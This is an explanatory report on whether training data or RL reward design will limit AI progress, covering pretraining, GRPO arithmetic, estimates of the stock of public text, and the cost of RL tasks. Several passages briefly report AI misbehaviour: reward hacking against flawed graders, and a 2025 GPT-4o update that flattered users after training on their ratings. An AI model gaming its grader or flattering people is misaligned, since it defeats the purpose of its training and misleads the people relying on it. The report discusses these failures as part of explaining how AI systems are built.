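# Whether data or reward design will limit AI progress, and how much user data matters

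## How AI models learn from data and from rewards

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their abilities from two kinds of training. In one, a model learns to predict existing text. In the other, it attempts tasks and a scoring procedure marks the results. Besides computing power, the first kind needs a very large body of text, and the second needs a supply of tasks that can be marked reliably. AI developers have already used much of the public text behind earlier progress, and people who build or study these systems disagree about what will run short next. Some expect it to be data, while others expect it to be well-built tasks with trustworthy scoring, or the signals that only people using a product for their own purposes can give. Others think no shortage will last long.

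### Pretraining

Training begins with pretraining. Software splits text into tokens, the units a model processes and generates, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable. People don't have to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

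The amounts of training data are large enough to compare with the whole stock of public human text. Lambert (2026) gives a usual range of 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, and says developers gather and filter 10 to 20 times as much as they finally use. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports 32 and 33 trillion tokens for the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

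After this stage, a model does little more than continue text. Lambert gives one such model the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was", and it continues with George W. Bush and then moves on to the governor of Florida. So developers next train the model on a smaller set of good answers, written by people or by other models. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, still trains the model to predict recorded text and changes only which text is used.

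### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own training material. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build RL tasks, describe the parts of RL training in an article for the research group Epoch AI. The environment is the setting in which the model acts, including the actions it can take. A task is an instruction plus a grader, which judges the result. For example, the environment may contain a code repository with failing tests. The instruction is to fix the bug, and the grader runs the tests. In another example, the environment is a copy of Airbnb's website, the instruction is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and the grader checks the answer.

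In each round of training, the model attempts one task several times. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. The grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure changes the weights so that the choices in high-scoring attempts become more likely and those in low-scoring attempts become less likely. The updated model then goes on to the next task.

On-policy data consists of attempts by the current version of the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared training on the current model's correct answers with training on correct answers sampled from its starting version. The two methods did about equally well early on, but training on the current model's answers did clearly better later, once the model had changed more from its starting version.

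The grader can be a program when the answer can be checked mechanically, as with the final result of a maths problem. Otherwise, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model to predict them, or they have a language model mark the work against a list of criteria. Training rewards whatever the grader scores highly, so a flaw in the grader can lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended.

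RL also gives much less feedback per token than pretraining. In pretraining, the model is corrected on every token it predicts. In the basic form of RL, a whole attempt, perhaps thousands of tokens long, receives one score, and the procedure applies that score equally to every token, even those in the sound steps of a failed attempt. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures of 23.8 trillion tokens for its Beam model's pretraining, then over 100 million attempts at tasks during four weeks of RL. That is roughly 200,000 tokens predicted in pretraining for every RL attempt. A grader can instead score each step, and DeepSeek's researchers got better results in maths that way, but this requires a grader that can judge unfinished work.

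### A worked example

How much a model learns from a task depends heavily on how often it already succeeds. The arithmetic is easiest to see in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* and still used for *DeepSeek-V4*. GRPO compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. Take the score of an attempt, subtract the group's average, and divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores spread:

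advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes 64 attempts and 2 succeed, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average score is 2/64, or 0.031, and the standard deviation is √(2 × 62)/64, or 0.174. Each success therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.031)/0.174, about +5.6, and each failure gets −0.031/0.174, about −0.18. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives a quick check: the advantage of a success equals the square root of failures divided by successes, here √31. Training therefore pushes the model strongly toward each success and weakly away from each failure.

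If all 64 attempts fail or all 64 succeed, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. The weights then do not change, although the developer has paid to run all 64 attempts.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a tidy result about the cases in between. With right-or-wrong scoring, the update from one task is the average difference between its successful and failed attempts, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. For groups of 64 that gives:

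| Successes out of 64 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Multiplier on the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +5.57 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| 32 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 62 | +0.18 | −5.57 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0 | – | 0 |

The +5.6 is a little misleading on its own, because a task with 2 successes in 64 still moves the model only about a third as far as an evenly split one. Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation, and the hard task then moves the model only about an eighth as far as the even split. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, left out the division for its Composer 2 model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that when every attempt in a group is equally correct, dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies trivial differences in behaviour.

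Chance also affects whether a group of attempts contains a success. If the model's true success rate on a task is 1%, the chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power 64, or 53%, so only about 47% of groups contain a success. At a success rate of 0.1%, about 6% do. This helps explain a rule of thumb that Barber and Denain heard from several interviewees, who wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2–3%, between 73% and 86% of groups of 64 contain a success.

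Smaller groups are more likely to give no signal. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to about 215,000 maths problems with known solve rates and found that 44% of groups would give no signal at the common group size of eight.

More attempts do not help with tasks that the model never solves, which *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the "dead zone". On the paper's hard problem set, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the problems within 16 attempts. The paper tested giving the model the opening part of a solution and letting it finish, which made a substantial share of the dead-zone problems usable again.

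That remedy relies on recorded solutions to make a reward usable. Pretraining does something similar on a far larger scale by raising success rates above zero before RL begins. Cursor's researchers tested the link on a smaller model. They trained three versions with different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then gave each an identical RL run. How well a version predicted code before RL was a guide to the reward it reached. Three versions of one model are weak evidence, but the result fits the arithmetic. The link also means that data and rewards are not independent alternatives, since more of one makes the other more useful.

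### What counts as data

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. Quantity is the amount of data of a kind the developer already has, such as encyclopaedia articles. Quality is how well the data shows a skill. Expert step-by-step solutions to hard maths problems, for example, are higher quality than ordinary ones. Coverage is which skills appear in the data at all. A developer may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of an analyst building one from scratch. Collecting more web pages increases quantity and careful filtering improves quality, but neither does much to supply records of skills that are missing from the data.

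Forethought also counts RL environments as data, and its examples of greater quantity include more coding environments of the same difficulty. Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments "a key bottleneck for scaling capabilities". Much of the apparent disagreement between them over whether data or rewards are the bottleneck comes from what counts as data. *DeepSeekMath* includes the questions and the model's own attempts in its "data source" but treats the "reward function" as separate, so only part of an RL task counts as data.

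Commercial practice further blurs the distinction between data and rewards. Companies such as Surge and Mercor, which used to sell human-labelled data, now sell RL environments as well. Developers also save successful RL attempts and use them as ordinary text data to train later models.

It is clearest to use "data" for recorded material that a model learns to predict or imitate, and "reward mechanism" for the environment, task and grader together. These definitions resolve part of the dispute. The remaining disagreement is about how to spend the next million dollars, for example on recordings of experts at work or on engineers who build graders.

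### Three uses of user data

User data, meaning records of people using an AI product, sits awkwardly across that line, because developers can use it in three different ways.

AI developers can fine-tune a model to imitate user conversations that ended in a good answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a method from researchers at Meta that also learns from users' corrections. When a user's follow-up message showed that an answer had fallen short, the method used the message to rewrite the answer and trained the model to prefer the new version.

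User data also provides realistic tasks. Cursor chose its RL tasks to match the most common uses of its product, and built its private benchmark from its own engineers' coding sessions. The benchmark's tasks have shorter descriptions than those in the public benchmarks Cursor compared (a median of 390 characters, against 1,185 to 3,055) and require larger changes (a median of 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10). In one task, the engineer complains in a line or two that a job reports failure although its retries succeeded, and the cause is a bug in a separate build tool. A contractor inventing exercises probably wouldn't come up with that problem. But user requests don't come with graders, so the developer still has to make them.

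The remaining use of user data is as a source of rewards, with the user's reaction serving as the grade. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals for an update of GPT-4o. The update made the model flatter people and endorse their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within three days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI judged that the ratings had probably contributed, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The reaction can also be whatever the user types next. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to learn from these messages, with a signal that falls close to zero when the new message is unrelated to the answer.

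The distinction matters because each use has different substitutes. Paid experts can write demonstrations and devise tasks, though the tasks may be less realistic. It is harder to pay someone to react to an answer the way a person who needed it would.

### When an input is scarce

All the inputs cost money, so a developer can compare them by how much capability one more dollar spent on each would add. The scarce input, or bottleneck, is the one where an extra dollar would add the most capability at present costs.

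Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the cost of an RL task at $200 to $2,000. Mechanize, a startup that builds such tasks, estimates that a developer then spends about $2,400 on computing power to train on each one. A $200 task therefore costs $2,600 in total, and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. The more expensive task is better value if it teaches the model more than 1.7 times as much, a threshold it easily meets if the cheaper task has a broken grader and teaches nothing.

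Total spending on an input is a poor guide to how scarce it is. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in a year, while projections put OpenAI's 2026 computing bill for research and development at around $19 billion. Those figures could mean either that good tasks are cheap and plentiful or that developers want to buy more and cannot find them. A developer that could move money freely between inputs would do so until none was better value than another. A lasting shortage therefore implies that something prevents developers from buying more, such as a finite stock or difficulty finding and supervising people who can do the work.

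The answer also differs by domain. Maths problems with checkable answers are plentiful and need hardly any environment. Training a model on office work in commercial software requires a working copy of the software, and one interviewee estimated that a faithful replica of a product like Slack costs around $300,000.

The shortage also changes over time, partly because RL tasks stop being useful as models improve. A task that a model never solves can become useful after further training, and a developer may drop it once the pass rate reaches about 70%. Forethought says the kind of shortage can change too. It argues that limits on the quantity and quality of text already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs, while task coverage could become the obstacle to automating AI research if skills learned through RL carry over poorly from one task to another.

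## The case that data is the scarce input

There are two arguments that data will run short, one about volume and one about coverage. The volume argument is that people have published a finite amount of text and training runs are growing toward that limit. The coverage argument is that many of the skills developers now want to teach have never been written down, or at least not where a web crawler could find them. A person can accept either argument without the other, and the evidence for them is quite different.

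### The stock of public text

The best-known estimate of how much text exists comes from Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index contains 250 billion web pages. They used Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped pages, to estimate an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index would hold roughly 440 trillion tokens. But they used a range for each input instead of a single number, and their median estimate was 510 trillion.

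Much of that text is useless for training. From experiments with filtered web text, the team judged that a developer could use 10% to 40% of it without much harm to the model. But a model can keep learning from the same text over several passes. Earlier research had found that repetition could be worth at most 3 to 15 times as much text, and the team cut the upper figure to 5 because few developers would train for enough passes to reach 15. For example, keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and counting each one three times gives 306 trillion. The famous 300 trillion figure therefore already includes repeats, and the distinct text behind it is closer to 100 trillion tokens.

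The team then projected demand. Training sets for notable language models had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and Meta's Llama 3 had used 15 trillion tokens. Because computing power also limits how much text a developer can use, the team averaged this trend with a projection based on compute. That projection relies on a rule of thumb that a fixed compute budget goes furthest with about 20 tokens for each of the model's parameters (its weights). Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so:

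tokens = √(20/6 × operations)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations would need about 408 trillion tokens, roughly the whole stock. The team expected runs of that size in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 for using the whole stock. Many developers train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. If they did this by a factor of five, the team expected the stock to be fully used in 2027 instead.

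This forecast dates from 2024. The same team had predicted in 2022 that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It later raised its estimate of the stock because well-filtered web pages turned out to be at least as useful as books and papers, and because training on the same text repeatedly worked better than expected.

The closest comparison from 2026 is MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained on 30 trillion tokens of human text and no text generated by language models. DeepSeek's 32 and 33 trillion tokens are in the same range. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports the largest figure, saying it can now use on the order of 100 trillion tokens to train its M3 model. But that total includes images and other media, so it can't be compared directly with a stock of text. Some text totals also include a lot of machine-written material. Tramel, in *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker*,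 lists over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, which was pretrained on 17 trillion tokens in total.

The published text-only training sets have reached 33 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the effective stock of 300 trillion, or a third of the distinct text. They have roughly doubled since Llama 3, whereas the earlier growth rate of 2.4-fold a year would have taken them to about 86 trillion. They would reach 300 trillion in two and a half years at the earlier rate, or in more than five at the recent one. Both timelines are compatible with the forecast, though some leading developers don't publish their totals and may have larger training sets.

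If text volume were not a real limit, developers would keep multiplying their supply of fresh human text without losing quality, or models would keep improving quickly while training sets barely grew. Training sets have grown slowly since 2024 and models have improved a great deal, much of it through RL, which is close to the second case. This is evidence against text volume being the scarce input today, but text collection would also slow if developers were struggling to find more text worth using.

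Developers can't easily buy more text in bulk. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Including private posts and messages might raise the total stock to 3 quadrillion tokens, but demand was growing so quickly that this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using them would also seriously violate people's privacy. The team still expected developers to get around the limit, probably through methods such as synthetic text and more efficient learning. Their estimate supports the claim that the stock of text is finite, but not the much stronger claim that progress will stop.

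### Skills missing from the web

Will DePue (2026), in *A Stargate for Data*, makes the fullest case that models are limited by what their training data covers. DePue, a former OpenAI engineer, describes the internet as a one-time subsidy to AI, because people spent decades building a near-perfect training set without meaning to. DePue argues that where models are still weak, the web almost always has little relevant data, because the records are private, expensive, on paper or nonexistent.

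Much of what is missing is tacit knowledge, which people use without writing it down. An accounts department, for instance, may have a sense of which invoices to query. This is the strongest part of the argument because it holds even if sample efficiency improves greatly. DePue accepts that models need far more examples than people do and that researchers may close the gap. But a model that could learn from a few examples would still need those examples, just as a brilliant new accountant would have to be shown how the department handles its invoices.

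DePue thinks RL has only postponed the data shortage. It let developers use a new kind of data, maths and coding problems with checkable answers, and much of that was online too. Now, in DePue's view, developers are running short of hard problems. This is plausible, because as a model improves, more of the existing problems become too easy to teach it much, and someone has to write harder ones.

DePue also expects the remaining data to become more valuable as models improve. A dataset that raises performance by one percentage point may not be worth much when a model can do half of a job, but it could be worth a great deal if it takes the model from 99% of the job to all of it.

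Leandro von Werra, in *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, links AI's success in software to the data programmers publish. They share their finished code along with its history, including edits, bug reports and arguments over proposed changes. Von Werra counts 28 million public code repositories, with over a billion saved changes and 500 million accepted proposals a year. Scientists mostly publish papers, which leave out the failed experiments and discussions. Von Werra also points out that early language models were good at recipes, gift ideas and news summaries, all plentiful online, and bad at maths and coding, where good examples were a small part of the training text.

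But code and maths are also unusually easy to grade. Von Werra credits the success in coding to the data rather than the tidiness of the problems, but offers no experiment that separates the two. DePue's claim that models would be as good at accounting or legal advice as at software, given the same coverage, has the same weakness. The coverage DePue has in mind includes RL tasks, which need graders.

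In some cases, a grader has already been enough without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and its AlphaGeometry learned from machine-generated geometry problems. Games and geometry have exact rules, so neither result is strong evidence about accountancy. The coverage argument would be seriously weakened if a model reached expert level in ordinary office work using good graders and hardly any records of people doing that work. It would also be weakened if developers bought rich records of a profession and their models stayed poor at it.

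### What developers spend on data

DePue puts total payments to data vendors at about $7 billion a year, not counting developers' own data work. The essay gives no source, but the figure is believable. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge, two of the largest vendors, at around $1 billion each, and DePue reports a rumour of $2 billion for Mercor.

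DePue also forecasts spending of more than $100 billion a year by 2030, arguing that developers will come to consider data as important as computing power. DePue calls growth of more than tenfold "quite reasonable", but ten times $7 billion is only $70 billion. Reaching $100 billion takes about fourteenfold growth, or nearly doubling every year for four years.

In 2024 the leading developers spent far more on compute than on data. Villalobos and colleagues expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck, but it hasn't. The whole industry's $7 billion in data spending is a little over a third of the $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research computing alone in 2026.

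This is a harsh test, because developers can't spend money on records that nobody has made or is willing to sell. It would be more telling if vendors' revenue levelled off while models kept improving in the fields those vendors serve, since that would suggest developers had found a substitute. So far, DePue reports that revenue is rising as the market moves from simple labelling to expert work. But the vendors now sell RL environments too, so their growth is as much evidence for a shortage of good tasks and graders as for a shortage of data.

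### Models as approximations of their data

A more radical argument holds that a model is mostly its dataset. James Betker made this argument in a short 2023 post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, after nearly a year of training generative models at OpenAI. Betker noticed that very different designs produced the same results if they had the same data, enough weights and enough training time. For example, two image generators built on different kinds of neural network produced the same images. Betker concluded that a name like ChatGPT or Claude refers to a dataset, and that everything else is a means of getting compute to approximate that dataset efficiently.

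Betker gives no measurements, so this is testimony from an experienced practitioner. The claim would be false if two designs kept clearly different abilities after very long training on identical data. Even if it is true, it doesn't make data the scarce input. Designs converge only with "enough weights and training time", which takes plenty of compute, so a developer short of chips would never reach that point. The post also came before most of the recent growth in RL. With RL, two developers who had identical text but different graders would end up with different models.

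DePue builds on Betker to predict that models will grow less alike as developers buy exclusive data, and sees early signs of this in OpenAI's lead in maths and Anthropic's in cybersecurity. *The Salience of Data*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, argues that data is the most likely lasting advantage because rival developers can get similar chips and hire similar people.

Von Werra also emphasizes data but expects nearly the opposite result. Anyone who can query a model can train another model on its answers, a technique called distillation, so competitors can benefit from an expensive dataset by querying the product built on it. On that account, good data is scarce for whoever collects it first, but later developers can get it fairly cheaply. If von Werra is right, competing models should remain similar even as their owners' private datasets diverge.

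Jack Morris makes a historical argument in *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, an essay that Freethink republished. Morris lists four breakthroughs and ties each to a new source of data:

- AlexNet, an image-recognition network, made use of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.
- The transformer, the design behind today's language models, made it possible to train on the text of the web.
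- RL from human feedback drew on people's judgements of which answers were good.
- Reasoning models learned from "verifiers", such as calculators and compilers, that can check an answer.

Morris infers that the next leap will come from a new source of data rather than a new method. But if data and reward mechanisms are counted separately, two of Morris's four breakthroughs are reward mechanisms, because a verifier is a grader and human judgements in RL are used to build one. The list is therefore better evidence that progress needs new sources of feedback than that it needs new recorded data. A large advance from a new method applied to old data would count against even this looser claim.

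Morris suggests video as the next source, since people upload about 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute. Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as roughly 30 tokens. At that rate, a year of uploads comes to about 28 trillion tokens, slightly less than Microsoft's training set. The conversion rate is crude, and video may teach things that text can't, but by this estimate it is a smaller source of tokens than it first appears.

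### How much past progress came from better data

Developers now need far less compute than they used to for a model of a given ability, a trend researchers have usually called "algorithmic progress". Anson Ho, in a newsletter for Epoch AI, gives a best guess that the compute needed falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He argues that the name looks wrong because that rate implies a million-fold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and their designs don't differ nearly enough to account for it.

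Millidge argues that most of the gain came from data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2, yet performs far better. Millidge attributes this to larger datasets that target the skills developers measure much more closely. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge admits to arguing from experience without detailed evidence, and proposes testing the claim by combining old and new training methods with old and new data while holding compute fixed. If the claim were false, new methods on old data would recover most of the improvement.

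For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel's team took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Models reached the same score with 12.0 times less compute when trained on the newer data, and with 3.7 times less when trained with the newer recipes.

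Millidge predicted this result, but the ratio needs some caution because the two gains overlap. Multiplying them gives about 44-fold, whereas the newest recipe on the newest data beat the oldest recipe on the oldest data by only about 15-fold. The largest runs also used about five million times less compute than GPT-4 is estimated to have used. Patel's team thinks careful filtering may matter less for big models, which have room to absorb mediocre text, and that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can hardly detect.

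The ranking also depends on the test. One of the collections, the Pile, includes code, patents and legal opinions. It did worse than an older set of ordinary web pages on these English multiple-choice questions, but it might have beaten that set on a coding test.

A rival explanation is that a few methods become more valuable as training runs grow. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by researchers at MIT FutureTech, found that such methods account for most of the efficiency gains in pretraining over the past decade. In one comparison that Ho reproduces, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at a tiny scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more compute. The study did not test gains from better data, so its evidence that scale matters doesn't rule out data as a cause. It also extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. Ho thinks both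 explanations are partly right and isn't sure that either is sufficient on its own, but favours data as the explanation for the most recent gains, because models kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute.

A result from September 2026 may be a counterexample. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the startup Magic reports matching DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about 50 times less compute, and credits "algorithmic efficiency". If methods alone produced that gain, their effect is larger than any that Patel's team measured for data. But Magic compared whole training recipes, which normally include the choice of text, so data may account for part of the gain.

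Even if better data drove most past progress, that doesn't show that data is scarce now. Most of the collections in Patel's experiment are different selections from the same Common Crawl archive, so the gains came largely from choosing better text from an existing supply. Selecting text costs less than hiring experts, but a fixed amount of text limits how much selection can help. It is unclear where that limit is, and AI may change the answer. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel's team cites, notes that automated researchers could find many of these improvements by trial and error, training models on different selections of text and keeping the ones that work.

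## The case that reward design is the scarce input

Other researchers and companies think models now gain more from attempting tasks than from learning to predict better-chosen text, and that developers are short of tasks worth attempting. A version of this argument predates today's language models.

In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), Richard Ngo asked whether training environments could hold back artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. If there are "easy paths", a learning system will become generally intelligent in many environments, whereas if there are only "hard paths", most environments will produce narrow skills and researchers will have to find the rare exceptions. Ngo leaned toward hard paths because researchers had once expected chess and Go to require general intelligence, but each time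 they ended up with a program that could play only one game. He thought human evolution was weak evidence for easy paths, even though nobody designed the environments in which it happened, because anyone able to ask the question must have come from an environment that worked, however rare such environments are.

One commenter could think of no failure in AI caused by a lack of environments. Nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a good simulator. Researchers still couldn't train a single program to master the standard set of 57 Atari games, and more Atari games would hardly have helped. OpenAI hadn't completed even one full pass through GPT-3's training text. Ngo conceded that the case for a bottleneck in 2020 was much weaker and said the post was mainly about the coming decades. The question there is whether anyone would know what to train on if the field had 10,000 times as much computing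 power and algorithms ten years more advanced.

The commenter also asked, with some disbelief, whether developers would ever own so many chips that their main problem was inventing tasks hard enough to use them on. By 2025, people in the industry were describing a problem close to this one.

### Mechanize's argument

Mechanize, which sells environments, has made this argument at the greatest length. Its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), set out to build simulated workplaces where AI could learn to automate the whole economy. Their essays end with job advertisements for engineers. They stand to profit if developers believe them, so their claims need support from buyers.

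In *Sweatshop data is over* (2025), Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil say that early AI products needed only simple labelling, which contractors did for a few dollars an hour. They say current models have mastered the basics but struggle with long projects, such as managing a large piece of software. They think interactive software environments teach this better than a fixed dataset, because a good environment keeps offering new challenges, as a game does for players of very different skill.

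*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train its ChatGPT Agent, and that developers pay for such copies once and reuse them for later models. The tasks stop being useful for training sooner, as the model learns to pass them, so developers still need people to write new tasks for the websites they have already copied.

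The complaint about grading is more persuasive. Developers had mostly rewarded coding models for passing simple test cases, and Besiroglu and colleagues blame this for tools that frustrate anyone maintaining complex software. If a model has to set up a web service and the test only checks whether the page loads, the model gets full marks even if the service runs on one machine, has no backup and leaves its passwords in a readable file. An infrastructure engineer would reject that work, but training rewards it. A researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass the tests, but some are much better engineered than others. Grading is harder still outside software, and Besiroglu and colleagues point out that no simple scoring script can determine whether an AI would make an effective lawyer.

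They therefore conclude that expert design is the limit. They write that the tacit knowledge of specialists is "now the bottleneck" and that getting it into environments will take full-time staff who work on the same problem for months. DePue's case for data starts from the same tacit knowledge but differs on what the expert should produce. A recording shows one good way to do a job, while a grader has the advantage that it can score approaches the expert never tried, including the model's own. But to build a grader, the expert has to spell out what counts as good work, which is hard when the knowledge is tacit.

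One of the founders' examples weakens their case and supports DePue's. They note that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, took more compute to train than GPT-3 and could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays and code. They conclude that what you train on matters. But AlphaGo Zero had a faultless environment and grader, while GPT-3 had ordinary text, so the comparison shows that a perfect reward for a narrow task is less valuable than broad coverage.

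The founders do recognise the need for breadth. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) estimates how many tasks it would take. DeepSeek trained R1 on about 600,000 maths problems, which at five minutes each would take a person about six years of continuous work. The RL run used 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A run a thousand times larger, comparable to the pretraining of a leading model, would need about 6,000 years of tasks if developers repeated each task as often as DeepSeek did. The founders treat 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude and compare it to the labour that went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V.

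This is the time needed to do the tasks, and writing them could take more or less. Six thousand years is about 53 million hours, or 6.6 million tasks of eight hours each. At the usual $200 to $2,000 per task, they would cost between $1.3 billion and $13 billion in total, and day-long tasks are probably near the top of that price range. A large developer could afford that, but it is less clear whether anyone could build and check 6.6 million sound tasks. Barnett and colleagues propose having models rebuild existing software, so that the original program supplies the correct behaviour, but they admit that writing thorough tests would still take a lot of engineering.

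### What builders and buyers report

Barber and Denain's interviews, published by early 2026, are better evidence because some of the 18 people they interviewed worked for the developers that buy environments. They also heard of a $20,000 price for an especially complex software engineering task, though that was rare.

An environment can cost much more than a task. Kourabi and Patel put the cost of a website copy at about $20,000. The Slack replica cost $300,000. But one copy may support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 200 tasks, the website copy adds about $100 per task and the Slack replica adds $1,500.

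The interviewees complained more about maintaining quality than about money. One founder of an environment company called maintaining quality during growth the "number one bottleneck". This founder said experts weren't especially hard to find, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Another founder said their company could earn more if it could produce more tasks that met its customers' standards. These accounts fit Mechanize's view that sound tasks are scarce, but they fit its explanation less well. If experts are available for hire, the shortage is of people who can supervise them and tell good tasks from bad ones.

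The interviews give a fair idea of how tasks go wrong:

- Contractors may quietly use a language model to write the task they are paid to write themselves.
- A hastily built copy of a website may be so full of bugs that training on it is useless.
- A code repository may still contain its later history, in which a model can look up the fix.

A builder usually finds the last kind of fault only by letting models try to exploit the task, fixing the flaws they find and repeating the process. One founder said this takes "many many iterations".

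A task that no model can exploit may still be impossible. Several interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, which helps because one legitimate success proves that the task is possible. When every attempt fails, the builder can't tell a hard task from a broken one without paying another person to solve it blind.

Software offers a rough measure of how much recorded work survives this kind of checking. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks whose makers started with about 450,000 proposed code changes. Among other things, they required each change to have a sufficient description of the problem, edits to more than one file, and tests that failed before the change and passed after it. They ended up with 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the changes. The description and file requirements account for some of the loss, so the figure overstates the shortage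 of graders. Still, most of the changes did not become usable tasks, even though software has better public records and more convenient tests than any other field.

Buyers' behaviour also suggests strong demand for environments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta build their own and still buy from specialists, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025). Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a shared one. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring failed startups just to turn the startups' private code into environments. If so, part of the shortage is a shortage of data, since a private code repository counts as data until somebody adds a task and a grader.

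### When an expensive task is worth buying

Mechanize argues that buying cheap tasks is a false economy, because the developer will spend far more on training with a task than on buying it. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assumed that each attempt at a task uses 500,000 tokens. They priced tokens at $15 per million, the price customers paid for the Grok 4 model, so one attempt costs $7.50. A group of 64 attempts costs $480, and using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400.

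That calculation gives the 1.7-fold threshold for preferring a $2,000 task to a $200 one. It can also account for reliability. Suppose 90% of the $2,000 tasks are sound, and unsound tasks teach nothing. Each sound $2,000 task then costs about $4,890, including training, and the $200 tasks are the worse purchase if fewer than 53% of them are sound.

But $2,400 was a projection for a year ahead. In August 2025, when they published the essay, Erdil and colleagues put a typical attempt at a leading developer at about 100,000 tokens, which brings the lifetime compute down to $480. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, guessed only $0.10 to $1 for a long attempt at a hard software task. In the discussion below that post, Greenblatt added that developers also train on many smaller tasks, and that the prices customers pay may be three times what the compute costs the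 developer. The threshold is quite sensitive to this:

| Cost of one attempt | Compute for 320 attempts | Total, $200 task | Total, $2,000 task | How much more the expensive task must teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7.50 (Erdil and colleagues, projection) | $2,400 | $2,600 | $4,400 | 1.7 times |
| $1.50 (Erdil and colleagues, August 2025) | $480 | $680 | $2,480 | 3.6 times |
| $1.00 (Greenblatt, high) | $320 | $520 | $2,320 | 4.5 times |
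| $0.10 (Greenblatt, low) | $32 | $232 | $2,032 | 8.8 times |

At Greenblatt's lowest figure, a developer would often do better to buy many cheap tasks and discard the bad ones. The case for expensive tasks is therefore strongest for long, difficult work, where each attempt uses a lot of compute. The case is also stronger if bad tasks do harm. The table counts only the money wasted on a broken grader, but a grader that a model can fool will also train the model to cheat.

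Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their main models. Some months later, before the year was up, Barber and Denain heard prices that were mostly lower. Greenblatt agreed with the forecast's direction but thought the figure might be ten times too high for the average environment. He found it more plausible for a few high-quality environments.

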